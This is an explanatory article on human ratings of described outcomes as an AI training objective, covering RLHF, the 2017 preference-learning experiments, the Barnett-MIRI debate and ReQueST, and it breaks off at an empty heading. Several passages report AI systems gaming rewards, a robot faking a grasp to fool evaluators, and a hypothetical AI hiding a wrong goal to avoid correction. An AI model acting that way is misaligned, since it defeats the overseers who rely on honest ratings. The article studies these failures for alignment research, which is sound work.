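# Human judgement of described outcomes as an objective for AI, and the limits of human evaluators

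## Background: how a human rating comes to stand in for what people value

Human judgement of described outcomes is a training objective for AI systems. People read or watch an account of what a system did, or of what resulted, and rate it. Training then pushes the system towards whatever earns high ratings. Developers use this objective when they cannot write the goal as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot meant to clean a table or scramble an egg. The formula would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a simple formula will often satisfy it without doing what its owner wanted. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) attributes part of the difficulty to users having only an implicit understanding of the task.

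Nobody can observe directly what people value, so researchers use ratings, which are easy to collect, as a substitute. They disagree about how well this can work. Some think that ratings of well-described results are good enough to train on. Others want people to judge only once the consequences are known, and a third group wants people to judge plans in advance, without taking the results into account. A fourth group expects any rating to fail once a strong enough optimiser pursues it.

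### Reward, policy and two things called "value"

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces it with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. At each moment the thermostat reads the temperature (the state) and turns the heater on or off (the action). It then receives a number, the reward, which is +1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks the action, such as "on below 70, off otherwise". Early in training the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, training shifts the policy towards the actions that brought more reward. In current AI systems the policy is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability.

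Reward concerns only the present moment. Say the room stands at 60°F on a winter morning. The reward is 0 with the heater on and 0 with the heater off, so the reward for that moment gives no reason to prefer either. The difference lies ahead, because an hour of heating leads to a long run of +1s. Researchers in reinforcement learning call the expected total of future reward a value function:

V(s) = expected value of (r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …), starting from situation s and following the policy

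An AI system has to estimate this quantity from experience, and the estimate can be called a "learned value function". Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe value systems as "hedonism with foresight". In one of their examples, a car has to reach the top of a hill and receives −1 at every step until it arrives, so the value of any position is the negative of the estimated time to the goal.

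The people who live in the house value sleeping well, keeping the baby warm and being able to afford the bill, and they would trade these off against one another in ways that none of them could list. The true value function, which nobody can write down or observe, would give every possible outcome a score reflecting everything they care about.

New insulation would change the learned value function but not what anyone wants. More +1s can be expected to follow from a cold room in a better-insulated house, and the learned value function will reflect this once training includes experience of that house. A thermostat could also have a perfectly accurate learned value function and still serve the household badly, because the function predicts +1s, which don't depend on the bill. The +1 is a proxy, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the true value function. A human rating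 is also a proxy, but an attractive one because it can reflect far more of what people care about than a temperature reading can.

### Rating an action and rating a result

Now suppose a person, the evaluator, replaces the thermostat's +1 with their own judgement as the training signal. If someone asks the evaluator at six in the morning whether turning the heater on was a good move, the evaluator has to forecast how the room will warm up and who will be awake to enjoy it, as a learned value function would. A rating given like this, before the consequences are known, is foresight feedback. If someone instead asks in the evening how comfortable the day was, the evaluator supplies the reward itself and doesn't have to forecast anything. A rating given after seeing the consequences, real or simulated, is hindsight feedback.

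A rating of what happened can conflict with a rating of the decisions behind it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) ask the reader to compare two short clips of a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, it escapes an almost certain crash with a scrape. Anyone who counts only what happened inside the clip must prefer the first, because the car has not yet hit anything. Most people will presumably prefer the second. Similarly, buying a lottery ticket can be a poor decision even if the ticket wins.

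Their measure of decision quality is regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible play. Where chance plays no part, it is

regret = V*(start) − (reward during the clip + V*(end))

where V* is the value function of an ideal policy. Take a task that costs one point per step until the goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both earn −2. The steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. The steps away have a regret of 4, two for the wasted moves and two for the moves needed to undo them. When Knox and colleagues collected real preferences from people in a grid-world game, regret predicted them better than the sum of rewards did. They suspect, all the same, that people can give either kind of judgement, and that training or the design of the rating screen can tip them one way or the other. If so, the wording of a question partly decides which quantity the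 developer collects.

Most RLHF research has assumed that evaluators add up the rewards they see. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what follows if evaluators instead judge decisions. The network that developers call a reward function has then learned the optimal advantage, which is how much worse an action is than the best one available. Reinforcement learning adds up these scores over future steps, even though each score already takes the future into account. In theory, choosing the highest-scoring action each time is still optimal, because the best action in every situation has an advantage of exactly 0 and no sequence of actions can total more than 0. Real networks make errors, though, and may score the best action slightly above 0. How much harm this does depends on whether the agent can return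 to where it started. If it can, it is rewarded for endlessly repeating a loop with a positive total.

Some older methods deliberately ask people for forecasts. In TAMER, a method from the late 2000s, a person scores an agent's actions as it acts. The agent learns to predict those scores and picks the action with the highest predicted score, without doing any planning of its own. TAMER assumes, as *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) puts it, that the human has already considered the long term. In simulations reported in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), TAMER did poorly when given plain rewards instead, while ordinary reinforcement learning coped. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, also found that the scores people give depend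 on how the agent currently behaves, so the same move may earn different scores at different stages of training.

Leike and colleagues prefer that evaluators rate results rather than individual moves, because anyone rating moves must first solve the credit assignment problem, which means working out which of a thousand earlier moves led to a win. That requires knowing roughly how to play well. An evaluator who rates results can leave this problem to the training algorithm, but the result must already have happened and the evaluator must be able to see it.

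### From outcome to training signal

Evaluators seldom see the results of an AI's work directly. For example, an AI agent might reorganise a small firm's accounts overnight, and the owner might rate the work in the morning. Seven links connect what happened to what the agent learns from it.

| Link | In the example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What the night's work does to the firm, its staff and its suppliers | Some effects arrive only after the rating |
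| Record | Ledger entries, emails, system logs | Some effects leave no trace |
| Outcome description | A half-page summary for the owner | The summary omits or flatters what is on record |
| Understanding | The owner reads it over coffee | The owner lacks the time or the accountancy |
| Judgement | The owner gives four stars out of five | The owner is tired, inconsistent or applies the wrong standard |
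| Reward model | A network predicts the stars for jobs that nobody has rated | Its predictions are wrong for unfamiliar jobs |
| Policy | Training changes the agent to raise the predicted stars | The agent finds work that scores well and serves the firm badly |

An outcome description is the text, log, video, summary or simulation that the evaluator sees in place of the outcome. Researchers call it partial observability when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. More ratings will improve a reward model that predicts the owner's stars badly, but they can't supply information missing from the description. If nobody recorded that a supplier went unpaid, the owner's ratings won't reflect it, however many there are and however carefully the owner gives them. More ratings will only train the model to predict more accurately how the owner rates summaries. Optimising the policy hard against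 a signal with such gaps can raise the ratings while true value falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) covers the last three links in the table. It became famous through the recipe that OpenAI used for its 2022 InstructGPT model and then, slightly altered, for the first ChatGPT. Lambert describes this recipe in three steps.

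1. Developers take a language model that can only continue text and fine-tune it on about 10,000 example answers, most of them written by people, so that it responds to questions and instructions.
2. Evaluators compare several answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on these comparisons: a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. For InstructGPT, evaluators ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs.
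3. The language model, which is now the policy, writes answers to about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The second step needs a way to turn "this one is better" into a number, and for this developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a hidden strength p, and says that a judge prefers A to B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Strengths have to be positive, whereas a network's output can be any number, so developers write each strength as the exponential of a score r. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) then gives

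P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts that evaluators will choose A 50% of the time. If A scores 1 higher, exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the prediction rises to about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. During training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the evaluator's choice. At a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the evaluator chose A and 1.31 if the evaluator chose B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty, which makes its scores better match the evaluators' choices.

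Two properties of the formula limit how well the score can represent human values. First, the formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. A reward model trained only on comparisons can therefore rank two disastrous outcomes, but its scores have no zero point to mark both as disasters. Second, the gap reflects how consistently evaluators choose, not how much the choice matters. If 95 evaluators in 100 pick an answer for its tidier layout, the gap is about 3. If they split evenly over which of two drug doses is safe, the gap is 0, though somebody's life may depend on it. Meta tried to restore some of this information in Llama 2 with a training penalty that required a wider gap between the two scores where evaluators had marked a strong preference. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the extra term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing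 improvements.

The third step has a brake built into it. The policy maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. A large β keeps the policy close to its origins, and a small β leaves it freer to chase reward. The brake is there because the reward model is only a proxy. Many of the algorithms also train a learned value function alongside the policy, which estimates after every word or piece of a word how much reward the rest of the answer will bring. So a single training run can contain a reward model that scores finished answers and a learned value function that forecasts those scores, and neither of them is the true value function.

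In the standard version for language models, an episode consists of one prompt and one answer, which gets a single score, and then the episode ends. An evaluator who compares two pieces of advice about a leaking roof sees only the texts, not what happens to the roof, so the rating is foresight feedback on anything the advice is meant to bring about. Knox and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper that the tuning of ChatGPT and similar systems makes most sense on this reading, with evaluators judging how good a reply is as a decision, taking the whole conversation into account.

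RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert lists it alongside fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the code. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons, but an evaluator still makes the comparisons.

### The experiments of 2017

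Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, brought this approach to modern neural networks by training agents to play Atari video games and move simulated robots without access to the score. Three processes ran at once. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise its predicted reward. A program picked pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sent them to a person, who chose the better clip, called a tie or declined to compare. A third process fitted the reward model to all the choices so far, using the Bradley-Terry formula on the reward summed over each clip. They also assumed that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability that a person prefers one clip never exceeds 95%, however large the difference in predicted reward.

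Most of the evaluators were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They were given a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair of clips. Christiano and colleagues asked them for hindsight feedback, with the instruction to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". For Atari, the contractors were also told to ignore how many lives the agent had left. People do not always follow such a rule. In Enduro, a racing game, they tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. This added a little forecasting to their ratings, which helped the agent do better than a standard agent trained on the real score.

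People labelled about 0.1% of the agent's interactions according to the abstract in the conference proceedings, and less than 1% according to the paper itself. For the Atari games, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover 275,000 steps of a 50-million-step run, or roughly 0.55%, which is consistent with the paper's figure. The reward model had to supply the feedback for the rest. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. Even so, DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* said that the number of clips people had to review, up to several thousand pairs, would have to fall before the method suited real-world problems.

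With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Atari was harder, with results ranging from better than the standard method to outright failure. In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright, a task for which no score existed. It needed about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The robot practised in simulation for some 70 hours, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but it produced a clumsier backflip. A backflip suits the method unusually well because it is hard to specify but easy to recognise, and it lasts only a second or two, with everything relevant visible on the screen.

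Other tasks in the same experiments lacked one or more of these advantages. In the game Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human ratings, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. In Pong, when the researchers collected all the comparisons from early play instead of throughout training, the reward model captured only part of the real goal. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies. The close match in the robot tasks applies to goals that are visible on video. The standard scores for these tasks also penalise large forces at the joints, which evaluators can't see in a video, so the researchers removed that penalty from the true reward before measuring how closely human ratings could match it.

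In another task, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object while evaluators watched through a camera. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI describes this as a policy that tricks the evaluators, but the behaviour didn't require any intent to deceive. Real and false grasps looked alike from that angle, so the evaluators approved of both, and training reinforced whatever they approved of. Because someone noticed that the hand was empty, the researchers could fix the problem, which they did by drawing thick white lines into the scene to help people judge depth. More ratings from the same camera angle would have rewarded the false grasp more reliably.

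## The view that human judgement of described outcomes is a good enough objective

Some researchers think ratings of described outcomes can serve as the goal of training despite mistakes like the false grasp. Leike and colleagues, who set out this approach at length, want enough evidence to say with confidence that a new system follows its users' intentions better than existing ones do, though they don't expect complete trust in any system. If an agent finds a way to earn ratings it doesn't deserve, they expect the people who are still giving feedback to notice and correct the reward model.

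Supporters of this view assume that a model can learn what people intend from their feedback, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett added that language models could already judge described outcomes about as well as an average person.

### Values that people recognise but can't write down

In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains why nobody should expect to write the true value function by hand. The paper discusses a proposal that Bill Hibbard made in 2001 and later withdrew. Hibbard wanted to train a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then build a powerful AI that would produce as much recognised happiness as possible. The AI would score highest by making huge numbers of cheap animatronic dolls.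 Adding rules would block particular methods without changing the AI's goal of maximising recognised happiness. If a rule required real humans, the AI could drug them, and if another rule banned drugs, it could stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains.

Formulas also leave things out. If a goal mentions two of the ten things people care about, an optimiser will often push the other eight to extremes for a small gain on those two. The people who write the formula can't anticipate every way to satisfy it either. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby machines.

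Soares suggests that a program could perhaps learn to classify outcomes from labelled examples, just as programs learn to find cats in videos even though nobody can write a rule for it. Irving and Askell (2019) make a similar proposal in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. People often can't give the reasons behind their moral intuitions, but they may still be able to say whether one particular outcome is better than another. A model trained on many such answers could learn people's rough sense of the rules. It would have to learn facts as well as values, because it can't reliably apply a rule that mentions gender, for example, unless it can recognise gender. Irving and Askell cite commercial gender classifiers with error rates of 1% on white men and up to 34% on black women.

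Leike and colleagues offer a short proof that a suitable reward function exists. They consider the set of all possible histories of an AI's behaviour that contain nothing its user would object to. If there is at least one such history, they can define a function that gives a reward only when the AI's history belongs to this set. An agent that maximised this reward would behave well. The proof is valid but, as Leike and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't establish much, because it doesn't show that anyone could learn the function from a feasible number of ratings.

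Learning also depends on which examples people think to include. Soares retells a machine-learning parable about a program that seemed to detect tanks hidden in woods. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny day, so the program had learned to detect brightness. Similarly, someone might collect examples of happy people and suffering people without thinking to add a smiling doll labelled as worthless. A careful system would notice the gap and ask about it, but it might first spend weeks asking about irrelevant details, such as wind patterns and altitude, and its programmers might lose interest before it asked whether brains matter.

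Language models have weakened this objection. According to Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), the most likely route to powerful AI once seemed to be agents trained from scratch in games, which would have known almost nothing about people. Language models start with detailed knowledge of human preferences from their training text. Such a model already knows that brains matter more than wind, so evaluators only have to teach it which parts of its knowledge should guide its behaviour.

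### Is judging easier than producing?

Leike and colleagues support their second assumption with an analogy from computer science. Suppose a driver needs a round trip that visits each of 20 towns once, using only certain roads. Trying every order could mean checking 19 × 18 × 17 × … × 1 routes, or about 120 million billion. Checking one proposed route means looking up 20 roads. Most computer scientists believe no fast general method exists for finding such routes. In the analogy, the AI finds the route and the evaluator checks it.

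Leike also gives everyday examples. Football spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare phones that they couldn't build. Companies assess their employees in a fraction of the time the work takes. Leike's most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12 hours, split between four reviews. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. Leike calls this agreement very high and compares it with the 70–80% agreement among people who rated answers for OpenAI.

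The comparison looks less favourable after allowing for chance. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of its papers, so two committees deciding at random would agree on 0.25² + 0.75², or about 62%. The reviewers' 77% is therefore only about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time, so the 70–80% for OpenAI's raters is between two fifths and three fifths of the way, at least as good as the reviewers' result. Both groups clearly beat chance, which supports Leike's claim that quick judgements carry information. But agreement doesn't show that the judgements are correct, because two committees can make the same mistake.

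Evaluating something is not always easier than producing it. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a signature is genuine, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell that a string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Leike and colleagues give yes-or-no questions as another exception, because someone who can confirm the answer could usually have given it. They would also ask the AI to explain its answer, since explanations are usually easier to check than to produce.

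Nutritional supplements are an exception among Leike's examples of consumer goods. People judge phones well but supplements badly, and supplements often contain less of the active ingredient than the label states. Supplements aren't harder to make than phones, but a buyer can see and use everything that matters about a phone and would need a laboratory to find out what is in a pill. Judging is easy when the judge can observe the relevant facts, and many of Leike's favourable cases, such as the scoreboard and the phone, are judgements of visible results.

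Leike doubts that the principle holds as well when something has shaped the work to pass inspection. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden flaw in an AI model, and a reviewer who has never heard of the trick will approve the code. If the code might be dangerous, the reviewer can't run it to see what happens, and rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the flaw. Leike therefore sets a modest first goal of building an AI that does safety research for people to check and needs no long-term goals of its own. Where people can't judge the work unaided, Leike would give them AI assistants that criticise it.

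### Barnett's argument

Barnett argued in four steps that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, showed that one part of MIRI's problem was easier than MIRI had suggested.

1. MIRI's researchers wrote that it would be hard to specify a function that scores outcomes as people would.
2. Such a function has to be legible, which means that someone can put an outcome to it and get an answer. An AI that merely understands human values doesn't meet this condition, because it could lie or stay silent.
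3. If someone describes an outcome to GPT-4 and asks whether it is good or bad, the model gives a sensible answer. It also generally does what its users mean, even when their words could be taken differently.
4. Developers could therefore soon use the answers of such a model as an adequate "human value function".

By "adequate" Barnett meant about as good as a human. He defended this standard with *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), an essay by MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the essay, someone wishes for their mother to be far away from a burning building, and the wish is granted by throwing her out of it. The wish left out that she should be alive and unhurt, along with much else the person wanted. Barnett read the essay as saying that a safe wish would have to contain every judgement the wisher would make. He argued that an ordinary person already has all those judgements,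 so a model that reproduces them should meet the essay's standard. Yudkowsky has since added a note to the essay saying that it was not about AI being unable to predict human values. He writes that the essay's point is that human values are complex, and that this matters because of what developers would have to get an AI to want.

Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that making AI safe is easy. He considered inner alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goal it has been given, unsolved. He also accepted that MIRI had always expected a superintelligent machine to understand people.

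In training, Barnett's function would be an AI judge, a model that rates outcomes in place of a human evaluator. Like the owner who never heard about the unpaid supplier, it could judge only what was in the outcome description. Soares described a starker case in 2015. An operator has a friend who must go into hiding. An AI can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend the savings on improving the operator's life. If the AI reports that the friend is safe either way, the operator will prefer the second report, and so would a language model with the operator's values.

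### How MIRI's researchers replied

Yudkowsky answered that getting an AI to predict something is different from getting the AI to prefer it. He had long expected that a superintelligence could predict what people would give a thumbs-up. He thought the difficulty was making it want what people want, and that complex values make this harder because there is more to get right.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, gave a reason why preferences might be harder to train than knowledge. Training can correct an AI's false beliefs about chemistry because they lead to bad predictions, but an AI with the wrong goal may make no mistakes to correct. Suppose developers want an AI to produce diamonds, but it wants to calculate digits of pi. If it has worked out that producing diamonds is the best way to be allowed to carry on, it will behave just like an AI that wants diamonds. One critic replied that developers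 decide what training penalises, and that half of the training examples could test conduct instead of knowledge. Another participant pointed out that for GPT-4, predicting a helpful answer and giving one are almost the same thing. This exchange is about whether a trained AI adopts its objective, so it doesn't settle whether ratings are a good objective.

Another objection was that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Barnett's supporters answered that the person on the phone would be too slow and know too little about the situation, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. This answer works, but it narrows what Barnett's argument adds. If the model judges about as well as an average person, it can provide far more judgements than people can, but not better ones, and an outcome that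 would fool most people could fool it too. The model would help with the shortage of evaluators, though how much depends on how reliable and cheap AI judges turn out to be.

Soares questioned whether human-level judgement is a high enough standard. He thought it was easy to know that one should call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. The hard part is picking goals that stay good when something very capable pursues them. The goals "do what people value" and "do what people give a thumbs-up" lead to the same choice in almost every dilemma anyone would think to write down. They differ when an outcome looks good to people but isn't, and in those cases the ratings favour the second goal. Collecting more ratings of ordinary dilemmas therefore can't teach an AI the difference.

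Barnett asked whether Soares thought ordinary people couldn't identify goals worth optimising. Soares said they couldn't, at least not directly, but that careful people might do so indirectly, by specifying a way to work out what is good instead of stating the answer. Soares expected much worse results if GPT-4 replaced those people, because small errors in its model of how humans reflect would lead to large differences in the final goal.

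### What people say and what they would say on reflection

One participant in the debate thought that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most of his supporters meant what people say when asked what they want or how they rate a situation. MIRI's researchers meant what people would endorse after ideal reflection, with more knowledge, more time and better arguments. Yudkowsky calls his version coherent extrapolated volition. The two meanings imply different true value functions, and so different answers about how far a rating falls short of the true value.

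Irving and Askell explain why people's immediate answers may differ from their considered ones. People have biases, such as favouring their own group. They may lack expertise, for example when judging whether an injury was malpractice requires knowledge of both medicine and law. They may not be able to give a question enough thought, such as how to design the best transit system. Sometimes the right answer also depends on local custom. Irving and Askell suggest defining the correct answer as the one a person would give after learning about their own biases, with access to all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They warn that real people may not work this way, since removing a person's errors would not leave a perfectly rational person.

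Trying to calculate what people would conclude is also dangerous. According to Soares, a powerful search for arguments that people would later be glad to have heard might find ones that cause psychotic breakdowns or religious conversions. Asking people to filter out the invalid arguments may not work, because someone labelling a wrong but extremely persuasive argument may be persuaded by it and mislabel it.

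Reflection may not lead to one definite answer either. Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) describes the aim of learning what humans care about well enough that an AI could make the world better for them than they could themselves. In the comments, Shah accepts that a person's life goals may depend on which convincing moral arguments they hear. He suggests that a target still exists in principle, because one could rank every possible course of action, take the best one, and find a function that recommends it. A commenter objected that the ranking would require the same difficult judgements that the function was supposed to settle.

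Barnett's strongest answer was that not every AI needs a complete theory of the good. MIRI itself had recommended starting with AI systems for limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, and had described even this as very hard. Barnett thought GPT-4 was real progress on this problem. The table separates five possible claims about a language model's judgements.

| Claim about the model's judgements | Main reply | Does the reply succeed? |
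|---|---|---|
| They match ordinary people's ratings of described outcomes, and anyone can consult them | An AI can know what people value without wanting it | No. The claim is only about what the model says when asked |
| An AI trained on them will want what people want | An AI can know what people value without wanting it | Yes, in that it needs a separate argument. Barnett agrees |
| They are good enough for a limited task whose results people can inspect | Some outcomes look better than they are | Partly. It depends on how hard the AI optimises and what the description reveals |
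| They are safe to maximise without limit | Some outcomes look better than they are | Yes. A strong enough search will find those outcomes |
| They show what people would want after ideal reflection | People's answers would change as they learned more | Yes, if reflection leads to a definite answer at all |

The fourth claim is a problem for Barnett because he defined the original problem as finding a function that an AI can optimise safely. Matching an average person's judgement doesn't meet that definition, though it does meet the standard he took from Yudkowsky's essay and may be enough for limited tasks.

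### ReQueST: rating outcomes before they happen

In the 2017 experiments, people rated clips of things the agent had already done. This is a bad way to teach a car to avoid cliffs, because the car has to drive off one before people can rate that outcome. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) had people rate imaginary outcomes instead. Their three-stage method, ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), is the most literal version of training on judgements of described outcomes.

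1. A program tries random actions, and neural networks learn from the results how the environment responds. This gives the researchers a learned simulator.
2. A program uses the simulator to invent short sequences of events. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a reward model learns to predict the labels. This repeats until the user is satisfied with the reward model.
3. The agent starts work. Before acting, it simulates the results of different actions and chooses those with the highest predicted reward.

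The reward model is a group of four networks, and the program looks for sequences that will teach them the most. Some are sequences on which the networks disagree. Others have the highest predicted reward, so that the user can spot anything that scores well but shouldn't, or the lowest, so that the user can check what counts as unsafe. The rest are as different as possible from anything already labelled. Each sequence τ is chosen to maximise

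J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how well the sequence serves one of these four purposes and p is how likely the simulator considers it. A small λ allows strange but informative examples. A large λ keeps them realistic, which makes them easier for people to understand.

Reddy and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will hit several people unless someone diverts it towards one. Suppose in training one track is always empty, or the train is already on the track with fewer people. Someone who wants to minimise deaths and someone who refuses to harm one person to save others will then give the same labels. Their labels differ only in the unusual case where both tracks have people on them and the train is on the track with more.

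In the clearest experiment with ReQueST, an agent had to reach a goal in a flat square and avoid a trap. It started in the corner far from the trap during training, and in the corner near it in the final test. Methods that only queried the user about real behaviour never learned that the trap existed, and their agents failed 75% of the time. With ReQueST, the reward model recognised every unsafe position and the agent never entered the trap. Early on, the reward model wrongly gave high scores to the area beyond the goal, so ReQueST queried the user about that area. The user labelled it neutral, which corrected the mistake before it could do harm.

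This was an easy test of human judgement, because the "users" were programs that knew the correct labels. The researchers also wrote the simulator for this task by hand and chose the starting positions so that the other methods would struggle. When the agent started in the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes worse. In a car-racing game, some of the invented sequences made no sense to a viewer until the researchers added further restrictions. Reddy and colleagues doubt that people could meaningfully rate outcomes in tasks such as managing public transport or planning a long course of drug treatment.

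Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried the method with real people. The agent had a first-person view of a simple 3D world and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the world. Twenty contractors each explored for eight hours, producing about 10 million video frames for the learned simulator. One contractor then spent eight hours rating 500 simulated clips by drawing a curve that showed how good each moment was on a scale from −1 to 1. Rating another 200 clips, which the program had chosen for their very high or very low predicted reward, took two more hours.

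| Agent | Apples eaten, out of 3 | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 2 on average | 3 to 20 times fewer in training than the standard agent, all by contractors while exploring |
| Standard reinforcement learning with the true reward | 3 | More than 900 before it learned to avoid the edge |
| Random movement | 1 on average | In about half of the test episodes |

In a second version, the agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks that it wasn't supposed to touch. The standard agent learned to push the blocks apart for a permanently high reward and barely collected apples. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, because its reward came from a model of human ratings and moving the blocks didn't increase it.

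These results are good evidence that people can teach an agent about dangers it has never encountered, but weaker evidence that human judgement can define a goal. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to draw higher curves as the agent got closer to an apple and negative ones near danger, so the contractors were largely applying a rule that the researchers had chosen. The best strategy under this rule was to stand beside an apple forever. The researchers fixed this with a hand-coded bonus of 100 points, given when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as happens when an apple disappears. They had also tried simple labels, with "good" for eating an apple, but only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten, and agents trained on these labels barely managed to eat one apple.

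The method works best when danger comes on gradually. A person can give an agent lower ratings as it approaches an edge, but a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets go. People must also be able to recognise danger when they see it. Rahtz and colleagues think this is a reasonable assumption for current tasks, but that future systems may interfere with their own rewards in ways people can't recognise.

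### When evaluators disagree

In the apple experiment, a single contractor provided the ratings in each round, so there was no one to disagree with. When people evaluate language models, two evaluators choose differently in 20–30% of cases, based on Leike's figure of 70–80% agreement. Leike and colleagues deliberately leave open whose preferences an AI should follow and how to combine them, and say their method would work with any answer. Soares asks whether children, animals and future people should count too, and worries that a very small group might decide for everyone.

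The usual training method answers the question without anyone choosing the answer. Suppose 60% of evaluators prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A scores about 0.41 higher. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the policy that best satisfies the training formula will prefer A to B by odds of

exp(0.41 / β) to 1

where β is again the strength of the brake. With β at 1, the policy gives answer A 60% of the time, the same as the evaluators. With β at 0.1, it gives A about 98% of the time, and the minority's preference almost disappears.

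Irving and Askell expect some disagreements to remain even after ideal reflection. They would like an AI to notice when a question divides people, and then either choose something acceptable to both sides or wait while people discuss it further. They think inaction is usually a safe choice for the large decisions that matter most in the long run, though not in emergencies such as a car's brakes failing. An AI can only respond this way if its training preserves information about disagreement. Bradley-Terry scores lose that information because an even split between people with strong opposing views produces the same scores as indifference, so developers would have to record who gave each rating and how strongly they felt.

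## The view that people should judge consequences after they are known

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI systems should learn from the effects of their actions. Silver and Sutton object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an agent's proposal before anyone has tried it. This is foresight feedback, and they regard it as the usual way of training language models. They would replace it with grounded rewards, which measure what an action did in the world. In their example, someone rating a cake recipe has to guess how the cake will turn out, but someone who has eaten the cake can report whether it was tasty. That report counts as a grounded reward because the eater is part of the world that the agent acts on. Silver and Sutton therefore object more to people judging before the outcome is known than to human judgement itself.

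Richard Sutton co-wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, and David Silver worked on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, a company valued at $5 billion that aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen in 2026 to start his own, which aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power, according to Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026).

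### Why forecasts limit what an agent can learn

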